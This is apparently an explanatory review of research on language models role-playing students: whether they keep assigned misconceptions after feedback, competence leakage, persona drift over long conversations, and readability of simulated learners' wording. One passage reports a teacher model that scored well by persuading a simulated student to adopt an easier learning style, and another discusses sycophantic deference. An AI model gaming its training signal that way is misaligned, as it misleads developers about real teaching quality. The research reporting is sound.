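The first part measures whether feedback works better when it addresses the right mistake. The second measures whether detailed feedback works better than a bare "wrong", even when the details are about something else. For Llama 3.3 70B, the parts are 0.02 and 0.08, so most of its small score does not depend on whether the feedback addresses the misconception.

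The score counts a flip only when the pupil changes to the correct answer. A pupil who changes one wrong answer, 63, to another, 53, after misaligned feedback has not flipped, but may have abandoned the original rule. A pupil with a high score therefore rarely reaches the right answer without the right help, but may not keep applying the same misconception.

### What seven models did

Do, Sonkar and Sachan tested seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. They drew about 1,000 problems from each of two datasets. Malrule pairs arithmetic problems with the wrong answers that known faulty rules produce. The other dataset contains multiple-choice questions from the British learning platform Eedi, with labels for the misconceptions behind the wrong options.

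The table gives the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, in that order, for the basic prompt.

| Model | Malrule flip rates | SFS | Eedi flip rates | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% / 68% / 59% | 0.09 | 66% / 59% / 51% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% / 89% / 73% | 0.10 | 90% / 86% / 78% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% / 93% / 92% | 0.01 | 95% / 94% / 95% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 95% / 94% / 93% | 0.01 | 98% / 96% / 97% | 0.01 |
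| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% / 95% / 95% | 0.01 | 98% / 97% / 98% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% / 94% / 92% | 0.02 | 96% / 94% / 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% / 94% / 93% | 0.02 | 97% / 95% / 97% | 0.01 |

Five of the seven models gave the correct answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the teacher said. A second prompt instructed the model to consider whether the feedback related to how it had approached the problem. This raised both Llama models' scores on Malrule to 0.14, the highest in the experiment, and hardly changed the other models' scores.

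The researchers report that models better at solving the problems have lower scores. They measured this ability by the flip rate after generic feedback. The score is calculated by subtracting that same rate, so part of the correlation comes from the calculation. Testing each model separately without a role would have been a cleaner measure. The pattern is still visible in the table, and model size alone doesn't explain it. Qwen3-4B is the smallest model, but it can solve most of these problems and scores no higher than models many times larger.

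The researchers also tested whether the models dropped the misconception because they had never committed to it. They asked each model to explain its wrong answer in one sentence before giving it feedback. According to an LLM judge, several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception. These models still abandoned it as readily as before, and their scores stayed low. Qwen3-4B gave poorer explanations, and with this extra step it more often became confused or switched to a different wrong answer.

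The stronger models inferred their hidden misconception well enough to explain it, but that did not help them keep it. This weakens the objection that hiding the misconception is unfair because a model that doesn't know its misconception can't tell whether a comment addresses it. The result is less informative about a simulated pupil like Raphael, whose prompt states the wrong rule and describes how he responds to teaching.

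### Solving the problem again

Do, Sonkar and Sachan argue that any hint of an error prompts the model to solve the problem again from its own knowledge. They call this "sycophantic problem solving", after sycophancy, the tendency of language models to defer to the person they are talking to. Language models often do this, so they might simply be agreeing with the teacher, but the evidence in the paper points more to the problem solving.

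To separate the two, they had GPT-OSS-120B sort the replies into six categories. For the pupil who answered 63, the categories look like this:

| Category | What the pupil does |
|---|---|
| Correct flip | Changes to 57 and explains that he forgot to borrow |
| Sycophantic flip | Says the teacher is right and changes to 57, with no reasoning |
| Different wrong answer | Tries again and gets 53 |
| Constructive pushback | Keeps 63 and asks why he can't take the smaller digit from the larger |
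| Passive maintenance | Keeps 63 without engaging with the comment |
| Confusion | Commits to no answer |

After all three kinds of feedback, most replies were correct flips that included an explanation. Sycophantic flips were rare, which suggests that the models were not merely agreeing.

In one example, Qwen3-80B-Thinking played a student who had answered x = 13 to |x + 1| = −14. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value is never negative. The targeted comment pointed this out. The misaligned comment warned against splitting the expression inside the bars, a mistake the student had not made. After the misaligned comment, the model replied that it had forgotten absolute values can't be negative, which the comment had not mentioned, and concluded that there was no solution.

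The categories are less reliable than the flip rates because judging whether a reply engages with a comment is harder than checking a final answer, and the researchers did not have people check the labels. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the targeted and misaligned comments, judged the replies, and was one of the seven models tested.

A later experiment outside education, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), found similar behaviour in newer models. The models were given real conversations between users and an AI assistant and wrote the user's next message. In some conversations, the assistant had just endorsed a claim the user had made. Real users objected to the endorsement 7% of the time when an LLM judge rated the claim correct and 12% of the time when it rated the claim incorrect. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, objected 16% and 58% of the time, respectively. In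 a conversation about black holes, GPT-6 Luna argued against the mistaken claim of the user it was playing, while the real user kept defending the claim.

The failure varied by model. Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did too, to roughly the same degree, but Luna showed no such difference overall. Both Claude models still objected far more often than real users did, and they objected more often when the assistant was wrong. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown narrowed the gap between its responses to correct and incorrect positions from 41 percentage points to 31. Huang did not measure what the models or the users knew, so the explanation is an inference here too.

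### Recording the belief separately

Ambati and colleagues built the simulated students that train AdaTutor with this failure in mind. Their system keeps a written record of which skills each student has mastered, lacks or misunderstands. After the tutor comments, one call to the model updates the record, and a second call uses the updated record to write the student's reply. What the student has learned is therefore set before the student attempts the problem again.

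They tested each of 40 cases with five kinds of feedback. Three resembled the comments in the earlier protocol: feedback on the student's actual difficulty, feedback on a different skill, and a request to try again. The other two were irrelevant information and the final answer without an explanation. The record changed in all 40 cases after feedback on the student's actual difficulty and in none after the other four kinds.

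The update prompt tells the model to leave the record unchanged after a retry request, irrelevant feedback or a bare answer. The perfect separation therefore shows that the model can recognise these kinds of feedback and follow the instruction, but not that the instruction matches how real students learn.

The reply also has to be consistent with the student's record. In a separate check of 180 replies during tutoring, an LLM judge found that only 61% were consistent with every relevant entry. Human raters looked at a smaller sample. In 31 cases, a reply reached a step involving one of the student's difficulties and the raters agreed on a clear verdict. They judged the reply consistent with the record in 21 of those cases.

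The experiment separates learning from repeating an answer, which the Selective Flip Score cannot do. When the tutor revealed the answer, the students gave it correctly 82.5% of the time, but they succeeded only 7.5% of the time when they tried the problem again without it. Relevant feedback raised their accuracy from 5.0% to 67.7% on new problems that needed the same skill.

### Training a model to hold its answer

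Do, Sonkar and Sachan also tried to train two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to update selectively. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies for each problem and kind of feedback. In these replies, the simulated student corrected itself after targeted feedback, but pushed back, kept its answer or became confused after the other two kinds. An automatic check then removed replies of the wrong type, which made up 0.2% of the Malrule examples and 14.6% of the Eedi examples.

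| Model | Gain in SFS on Malrule | Gain in SFS on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.555 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.090 |

These are large changes for models that started between 0.00 and 0.14. They came mostly from the models flipping less often after misaligned and generic feedback, while most flips after targeted feedback remained. The gains on Eedi may be smaller because its misconceptions are more finely divided and so harder to tell apart.

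The researchers then added two more kinds of training to the first. One was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to the same comment, one good and one bad. The bad replies came from the model's own failures. This training changed the scores only modestly.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for each. After targeted feedback, a flip earned 1 and anything else −1. After misaligned or generic feedback, a flip earned −0.5 and anything else 0.5. When the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

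[(2F_T − 1) + (0.5 − F_M) + (0.5 − F_G)] / 3 = ⅔ × SFS

so a model can raise its average reward only by raising its score. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, this training increased flips after targeted feedback without increasing them after misaligned feedback. The exception was Llama on Eedi, where the score improved but both kinds of flip became more common.

Models trained on the Malrule dataset also improved substantially on the Eedi dataset, and vice versa, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of particular misconceptions.

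But both datasets use the same sentence as generic feedback. A model could learn to keep its answer whenever it sees that sentence, and the transfer test wouldn't reveal this. Success at distinguishing targeted from misaligned feedback is better evidence because it can't depend on one fixed sentence, although GPT-OSS-120B wrote the targeted and misaligned comments for both datasets. A stricter test would use comments written by teachers and many ways of telling a pupil that an answer is wrong.

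The example replies are also limited because they reflect a language model's version of how a pupil should react. Neither the training nor the test used real pupils' responses to the three kinds of feedback.

### What real learners do after feedback

The score counts any correction after a bare "wrong" as a failure, but real pupils sometimes correct themselves. A child who knows how to borrow and made a careless slip may only need to look again. A misaligned comment can also help by accident. The remark about taking one off the tens digit doesn't address Raphael's mistake, but he can infer from it that he is expected to borrow. A perfect score of 1 may therefore be less realistic than a lower one.

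The closest human comparison is a trial on the Eedi platform with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). When pupils in one group chose a wrong option, they saw a short written hint about the misconception behind it, then tried the same question again and got it right 65.4% of the time. Pupils who instead chatted with a human tutor succeeded 91.2% of the time.

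Six of the seven models corrected themselves more often after being told only that they were wrong than these pupils did after a hint written for their mistake. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected itself 51% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and pupils answered different questions, and some pupils may have barely read the hint. But it suggests that the models recover too easily, whether or not they recover selectively.

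Older experiments with children compared feedback on the specific mistake with less specific help. In *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, Nicolson (1992) divided a class of nine-year-olds into two matched groups, who practised subtraction on a computer for two 30-minute sessions. One group's program diagnosed each error, including the one Raphael makes. The other group's program responded to errors with "Bad luck, please try again" and explained the correct method only if the child made three errors on a problem.

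Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the group with diagnosis and 0.30 in the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The diagnosed group did eliminate significantly more of its systematic errors, which supports the assumption that feedback on the actual misconception matters. The study was small, and a few children with low starting scores accounted for most of the effect. It also measured improvement over two sessions, not the next answer after each comment.

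Other studies found no advantage in addressing a student's specific mistake. Nicolson describes an experiment from *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) in which human tutors either explained why a student's method was wrong or ignored the error and retaught the correct method. Both approaches worked equally well.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a similar result with 400 adults learning to write equations for problems about fences. Explaining a person's own error had no detectable benefit on a later test over a standard explanation of the correct equation. Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than only showing the correct equation.

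In these two studies, every group that received feedback also received the correct method, the correct answer or help in reaching it, so the studies don't show that telling learners only that they are wrong is enough to correct a misconception. They also point to a gap in the three-comment protocol, which has no condition where the teacher explains the right method without mentioning the mistake. Real learners often benefit from such an explanation, so a simulated learner that responded only to a diagnosis of its misconception would be too resistant to correction.

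Telling learners only that an answer is wrong helps more if they can work out the right one. Marsh and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in which people learned words of Luganda, a Ugandan language. They corrected their errors only after seeing the right translation, not after merely being told that theirs was wrong. Nobody can deduce that "leero" means "today", and a pupil who has never learned to borrow in subtraction is in a similar position. A pupil who has merely forgotten a step may recover it.

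Real students also start over when they learn that an answer is wrong. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (2014) describes students doing online homework who try formula after formula, submit a result, and begin again from zero when it fails. A model that solves the problem again is therefore like a student in that respect. But a student has only the knowledge that led to the first mistake, while the model has the correct method available and nearly always finds it.

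The Eedi trial allows a rough estimate of real pupils' score. It had no misaligned or generic feedback, but a pupil who rules out their first choice and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. If pupils did this whenever the feedback didn't help, their score would be 0.654 − 0.333, or about 0.32. The score would be higher if many stuck to their first answer, and lower if many found their own slips. To score only 0.11, the highest figure for any untrained model on Eedi, pupils would have to correct about 54% of their mistakes after misaligned or generic feedback, nearly as many as after a hint written for the mistake they had made.

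## Whether the role holds through a conversation

A single comment from a teacher often makes a simulated pupil give up its misconception, and a practice conversation contains dozens of comments. Teachers who practised with Raphael got about 38 replies from him on average, and one correct subtraction among them could mislead a teacher about what he knows. Drift also matters when a human student learns by teaching a simulated novice. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the novice is too competent, the student may stop explaining and checking and accept its answers.

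### Leakage in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues analysed 130 conversations between human teachers and three simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil replies. Besides Raphael, the pupils were Cecilia, a first-grader, and Caleb, a fifth-grader. Cecilia adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first, and doesn't know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Caleb identifies a mystery powder by comparing all five of its properties with those of six known substances, and doesn't realise that fewer tests could identify it. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb.

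Human annotators marked 488 replies that broke a pupil's profile. Xu and colleagues divide competence leakage, which they also call over-competence, into two forms. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses knowledge or a procedure that the profile rules out, as when Raphael correctly answers 295 to 325 − 30. In metacognition leakage, the pupil recognises a mistake or learns when it should not. When a teacher offered Raphael a hint, he replied that he had probably gone wrong by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, although he should have insisted that his method was right.

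Under-competence is the opposite failure, in which the pupil can't do something that, according to the profile, they can do. For example, Raphael answered "I don't know" to 120 − 70. A few violations fit none of these types. In one, Raphael was asked whether he was ready to look at his work again and replied that he liked to solve it his way. His profile includes a similar phrase for when he resists lessons on borrowing, and the model seems to have used it in the wrong place.

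| Pupil | Replies | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage | Under-competence or other only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecilia, adding | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% | at least 55.8% |
| Raphael, subtraction | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% | at least 20.7% |
| Caleb, mystery powder | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% | at least 33.9% |

(The last column gives minimums because one reply can show both forms of leakage.)

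Xu and colleagues describe over-competence as the main problem in all three scenarios, but it accounts for at most 44% of Cecilia's violations. An older model played her, so the difference could come from the model as much as from the task. Knowledge leakage was more common than metacognition leakage for every pupil. This may be because of what the teachers asked, which the researchers did not control, rather than because knowledge is harder to withhold. A teacher who mostly asks for answers gives the model few chances to comment on its own mistakes.

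The violations make up 14.6% of all replies. This overstates how often these simulators fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least one violation.

A month earlier, Jiang and colleagues used the term competence leakage more broadly, for any simulated student whose level comes from the model instead of the learner. On their third-grade mathematics questions, role-played pupils scored about 50%, while real pupils averaged 83%, so leakage in this sense can also make a simulated pupil weaker than a real one.

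### Replaying the failures

To find out whether the conversation contributes to leakage, Xu and colleagues took questions on which Raphael or Caleb had shown too much competence and put them to models again. They tested five configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to "none" and to "high". Each configuration answered every question three times under each of four protocols:

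- Single question. The model receives the pupil's profile and the teacher's question. If the question makes no sense alone, GPT-5 rewrites it or puts one or more of the teacher's earlier questions before it.
- History in the system prompt. The earlier conversation follows the profile as a block of text, and the teacher's question comes next.
- Original turns. The model receives the same conversation as a sequence of messages, with the pupil's earlier replies presented as its own.
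- Regenerated turns. The model writes all the pupil's replies from the beginning. GPT-5 adjusts the teacher's lines where they no longer fit, under instructions not to add hints or corrections.

The table gives the share of replies that broke the profile when GPT-5.3-chat, the model that originally failed, answered again. It counts any violation, even one that differs from the original violation.

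| Protocol | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Regenerated turns | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Single questions produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a simulated learner on isolated questions may not be enough. The results support that, but GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile in more than 60% of its answers to single questions, which means many of these failures don't depend on a conversation.

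The way the researchers chose the cases probably exaggerates the effect of history. Each case paired a question with a history that had already led to a failure. The two protocols that keep this pairing intact have the highest failure rates. The other two change or remove the history, so some failures would disappear even if conversations did no harm in general. The test also left out questions that the pupil handled well in conversation but would have failed in isolation. The original histories may also contain earlier leaks, since Raphael's conversations averaged more than five violations each, and a model may keep solving problems correctly if it has already done so earlier in the conversation.

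The samples were probably small. The percentages in the table are exactly what 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each tested three times, would produce. If so, the subtraction results for the single question and the regenerated conversation differ by only five replies out of 60.

The LLM judges were also told that a person had judged the original reply a violation, and why. They were instructed not to assume that the new reply repeated the violation, but this information could still have influenced them. In a manual review of about 200 replies on which at least three of the four judges agreed, the reviewers' verdict matched the judges' 81% of the time.

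More capable models generally broke the profile less often. In the test of misconceptions under feedback, by contrast, the models that were better at solving the problems were worse at maintaining their misconceptions. The prompts may explain the difference, because a model that follows instructions well gets more guidance from Raphael's explicit profile than from a single wrong answer. The replay test is also harder for GPT-5.3-chat than for the other models, because it uses only questions that GPT-5.3-chat had failed.

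Extra reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on single questions but slightly more often under the three protocols that included a conversation. Reasoning first may lead the model to the correct answer, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Differences this small in a single model could also be due to chance.

### A hundred rounds in character

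Xu and colleagues compared conversations with isolated questions but did not track how leakage changed during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tracked this for fictional characters in *Persistent Personas?*. Seven models played eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds, each made up of one user message and one reply. The largest models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron.

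Each character had two kinds of conversation. In one, the user asked interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book was. In the other, the user made requests taken from real conversations with AI systems, such as a plan for four days in Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from the empty start to the full length, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Any change in the answers therefore had to come from the preceding conversation.

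According to an LLM judge, the models' knowledge of the character, their style and their ability to stay in character all declined. They declined more when the user was asking for help with tasks, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of text. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no role. By the last round, the researchers also found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished replies in a role from replies without one. Larger models drifted less from their roles, but they all still drifted.

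If a simulated pupil's role faded, it would become as good at arithmetic as the model is without a role. The experiment gives some indirect evidence that this happens. At the start, models in a role carried out general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, less well than models without one. Over the interviews, their answers improved until they were about as good. In the task conversations, quality rose at first and then fell, with or without a role. A simulated pupil that makes more mistakes late in a long session may therefore be making them because of the conversation's length rather than its profile.

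A lesson with Raphael mixes the two kinds of conversation, with interview-like questions such as "How did you get 351?" and tasks such as "What is 325 − 30?" The results may not carry over exactly to such a lesson, because Lestat has a history and a manner of speaking but no wrong rule for subtraction. The user's messages also followed a fixed list, whereas a teacher reacts to what the pupil says.

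### Traits that models describe but stop showing

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* measured drift in simulated students with ADHD, using five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts set the intensity of the student's symptoms to high, moderate or low. The student then talked about the school day with a friend, played by another language model, for nine exchanges.

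After every three exchanges, the researchers had the model complete an ADHD questionnaire as the student. The model did this in a separate copy of the conversation, so answering could not remind it of its role. Three LLM raters, who did not see the student's prompt, scored those three exchanges on the same scale of 0 to 36.

Between the first and last measurements, high-intensity students' descriptions of themselves changed by only 0.1 points, while the symptoms that raters observed fell by 4.0 points. For moderate-intensity students, they fell by 2.8 points. Another version replaced the friend with a fixed set of questions about lectures, group work and homework, each with two standard follow-ups. In that version, observed symptoms fell by only 0.1 points at both intensities.

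The experiment can't show whether the fixed questions helped the model stay in role or only gave the student regular occasions to mention the symptoms. In either case, Raphael might keep saying that he can't borrow while still answering 295, so a developer would need to give him subtractions that require borrowing throughout the conversation instead of asking him about himself. The experiment also measured visible traits rather than withheld knowledge, and it used a questionnaire designed for adults.

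Consistency within the conversation can be misleading too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* tested simulated students with a preferred learning style, such as lectures or interactive lessons, in conversations of 10 to 60 turns with a simulated teacher. It measured the share of the student's lines that fitted the prompt and the share that contradicted none of the student's earlier lines. As a third measure, it compared two sets of answers to questions about the student, one inferred from the conversation so far and the other taken from the prompt.

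Gemma 2 2B, a small model, scored 93% for not contradicting itself but only 51% for fitting the prompt. A simulated student can therefore be coherent throughout without being the student the developer specified. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which developers trained a teacher model on a simulated student. The teacher could easily persuade the student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, and so score well without teaching better.

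### Reminding the model of its role

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders in the same kind of ADHD conversation. They ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played the student. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's, and four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn.

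The researchers varied the timing and content of the reminders. Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, a reminder came whenever the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder either repeated the whole persona or told the model in two sentences to remember it. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent and initial behaviour and wrote a specific correction. Each reminder stayed in the conversation only for the student's next reply.

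| Reminder | Average score at start | Average score at end | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole persona, fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two sentences, fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

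Intervening only after drift had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and the typical conversation received more general reminders (four or five, compared with three). Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not significant when the researchers analysed the high- and moderate-intensity students separately.

Specific corrections worked best, although the figure of 87% covers only the period after reminders could begin to take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with specific corrections lost 7.7 points on average, compared with 19.9 for those with no reminders. Roughly six of those 7.7 points had gone before the first correction. The separate model also wrote its corrections from the same questionnaire items that the judges used to measure success, so the student may have learned to display those items without becoming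 more faithful in other ways. (The scores, moreover, measure faithfulness to the student's behaviour in the first four turns, which may already have been wrong.)

A general reminder of the persona helped only briefly. When Leins and colleagues repeated the persona at fixed points, the average score rose by 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points across intervals without one. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep decline at the beginning, but the rise and fall of the scores suggests that a few reminders won't be enough in a long lesson.

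It's unclear how far a role fades if nobody intervenes. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They had models play customers who were shopping or booking flights, and measured how much each model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which received the customer's goal and the same conversation. If D is this difference, they estimate its change from one turn to the next as

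change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. A negative b is weaker evidence of a stable level than it appears, because short, noisy series tend to produce one even when nothing pulls D back. Leins and colleagues found that symptoms were still declining at turn 28 in conversations without reminders. They suggest that a sales agent's questions keep bringing a customer back to the goal, whereas a friend's questions about school don't necessarily bring up the student's symptoms.

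### Why the role weakens

An early explanation for drift is that the instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and began to follow the other copy's.

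In a smaller model from the same family, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier piece of text as it produces the next one. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. They point out that the two declines merely occur together and offer the causal link as a hypothesis. Both models are now several generations old.

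The short-lived effect of reminders fits this explanation, since a reminder puts the instruction close to the next reply. But distance can't explain why GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile so often when it received only the profile and one question. A growing conversation also doesn't always displace a role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated a personal assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, which had suddenly begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the description of Paul only at the start of a session and left it out of every later turn.

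When Fraile Navarro included the description in every turn, the failure occurred in none of 46 tests, compared with 37 of 40 sessions when he included it only in the first turn. The failure was no more frequent after 15 automated messages than after one, and the assistant resumed the role of Paul whenever Fraile Navarro restored the description. The missing description therefore mattered much more than the number of messages. Paul is an easier role than Raphael, though, because an assistant with a different name doesn't have to hide any knowledge.

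The failure could also go unnoticed. Without the description, some sessions returned to normal-sounding conversation after the user objected, but only one of 18 such agents then identified itself mainly as Paul, compared with all 17 in sessions that kept the description. Developers of simulated pupils should check that the software still sends the profile when a teacher resumes a lesson, because the conversation can sound friendly and plausible without it.

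The teacher's questions offer a more direct explanation for leakage, because a subtraction problem calls for a correct answer. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, most models solved the problem correctly after a single comment, when the prompt was still recent. Requests for help weakened models' portrayals of fictional characters more than interview questions did, even after accounting for the amount of text. With simulated ADHD students, however, questions that called for the assigned traits kept them visible.

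Neither explanation accounts for what a model drifts towards. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* came to resemble the model when it had no role, and agents that lost the description of Paul usually called themselves Claude. This suggests that training gives a model a default character that it returns to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar view, that a model talking without a human partner settles into the behaviour that training reinforced most.

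Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant end of this scale, and ghosts and bards were at the other. When the models had no role, their activity was close to the assistant end. In two of the three models, "fool" was among the roles least like the default, which may be relevant to playing someone who doesn't know the answer.

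The researchers then directly pushed the models' internal activity away from the default assistant character, and the models adopted roles more completely. Before the change, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the change, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. This is good evidence that the default character affects role-play and isn't just a convenient description of the output.

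In ordinary conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. Practical tasks and technical questions kept the models close to their default assistant persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. "What is 325 − 30?" is a practical task, so it should draw a simulated pupil towards the assistant. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues gave the models no role in these conversations and studied drift away from the assistant, not back to it.

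The three explanations are compatible. The default character determines the direction of drift, a teacher's question can bring that character out at any moment, and an instruction far back in the conversation may do less to suppress it. The evidence is weakest for the claim that distance alone causes leakage. To separate the effect of distance from that of the questions, researchers could give Raphael the same subtraction after 30 turns of chat about football and after 30 turns of hints about borrowing. If he answered 315 after the football and 295 after the hints, the teacher's questions would be responsible, not the length of the conversation.

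## Whether the learner sounds its level, and who can judge

A simulated learner can sound too advanced for its level. It can also sound right for that level while showing knowledge it shouldn't have, so evaluators have to measure wording separately from knowledge.

### Measuring the wording

The simplest measure of wording is sentence length, the average number of words in a sentence. Another is word frequency, or how often a word occurs in a large collection of text, where "swap" is common and "subtrahend" is rare. A readability formula combines sentence length with some measure of how hard the words are. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses syllables for this, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

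grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A child might explain the tens column of 325 − 74 by saying, "I took the small one from the big one, so I got five." The sentence has 13 words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 5.07 + 11.80 − 15.59, or 1.3. An expert might say, "Regrouping is necessary because the upper digit in the tens column is insufficient." This sentence also has 13 words, but they contain 25 syllables, so its grade is 5.07 + 22.69 − 15.59, or 12.2. Since the sentences have the same number of words, the 11-grade gap comes entirely from the expert's longer words.

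The formula does not measure what a sentence means. The table adds two sentences so that each kind of wording appears with both Raphael's wrong rule and the correct method.

| | Raphael's wrong rule | Correct method |
|---|---|---|
| Child's wording | "I took the small one from the big one, so I got five." (grade 1.3) | "I can't take seven from two, so I swap a hundred for ten tens." (grade 3.4) |
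| Adult's wording | "Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger digit is always permissible." (grade 11.2) | "Regrouping is necessary because the upper digit in the tens column is insufficient." (grade 12.2) |

The child's sentence about swapping a hundred best matches Raphael's Grade 3 level by readability alone, but his profile rules it out.

Readability formulas are also imperfect measures of wording. "Quark" and "duck" both have one syllable, and only word frequency separates them. The formulas give absurd results for very short texts. The one-word reply "Yes" gets a grade of −3.4, and "Insufficient" gets 32. This is a serious problem for simulated learners, because real pupils in a chat often write only a word or two. Milička and colleagues instead measured the length and compressed size of simulated children's replies.

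### Keeping to beginner's Spanish

*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* used readability formulas to track the tutor's wording, not the student's, through a conversation. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each played both tutor and student in Spanish lessons. The tutor's prompt set the level at A1 (beginner), B1 (intermediate) or C1 (advanced) and described what a learner at that level can do. The student's prompt was the same every time and didn't mention a level. Each model held 30 nine-turn conversations at each level, for a total of 360 across the four models.

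The study scored the tutor's messages with three readability formulas for Spanish, on which higher scores mean easier text. Two adapt a Flesch formula that counts syllables, and the third counts letters. All four models wrote the easiest Spanish at A1 and the hardest at C1. On one of the syllable-based scales, messages scored 4 to 9 points lower at B1 than at A1, and 12 to 17 points lower at C1 than at A1. But the tutor's messages became longer and harder to read as the lesson went on, and the differences between levels shrank. Even at C1, average scores corresponded to text that Spanish schoolchildren can read, so the tutor may never have written at an advanced level.

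The student may have caused some of this drift. All the tutors replied to a student given the same prompt, which could by itself have made their language more alike. A human beginner would have kept writing beginner's Spanish, and the tutor might then have stayed closer to A1.

A tutor that writes simply doesn't have to pretend to know less Spanish than it does, and it can use everything it knows to choose easy words. If its wording still drifts within nine turns, a simulated learner's wording probably can too. But the measures are less useful for a learner, because a real beginner makes mistakes. For "Yo tengo hambre" ("I am hungry"), a beginner might write "Yo tener hambre", with the verb left in its dictionary form. Both sentences have the same number of words, syllables and letters, so all three formulas score them the same. The study also measured surprisal, which is how improbable a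 language model finds a text. Surprisal could probably detect the beginner's mistake, but it differed only slightly between the tutor's levels.

### What teachers noticed

Teachers of real children can notice things that formulas don't measure. Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated students in an average of about 35 conversations each. The conversations came from MathDial, a collection of 2,861 dialogues in which 90 teachers helped a sixth-grader, played by GPT-3.5, with a word problem the pupil had got wrong.

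The teachers often said the students' language was too complex for children. Two pointed to the heavy use of formulas, and one explained that real pupils talk through a problem in ordinary words, which makes it easier to check what they have understood.

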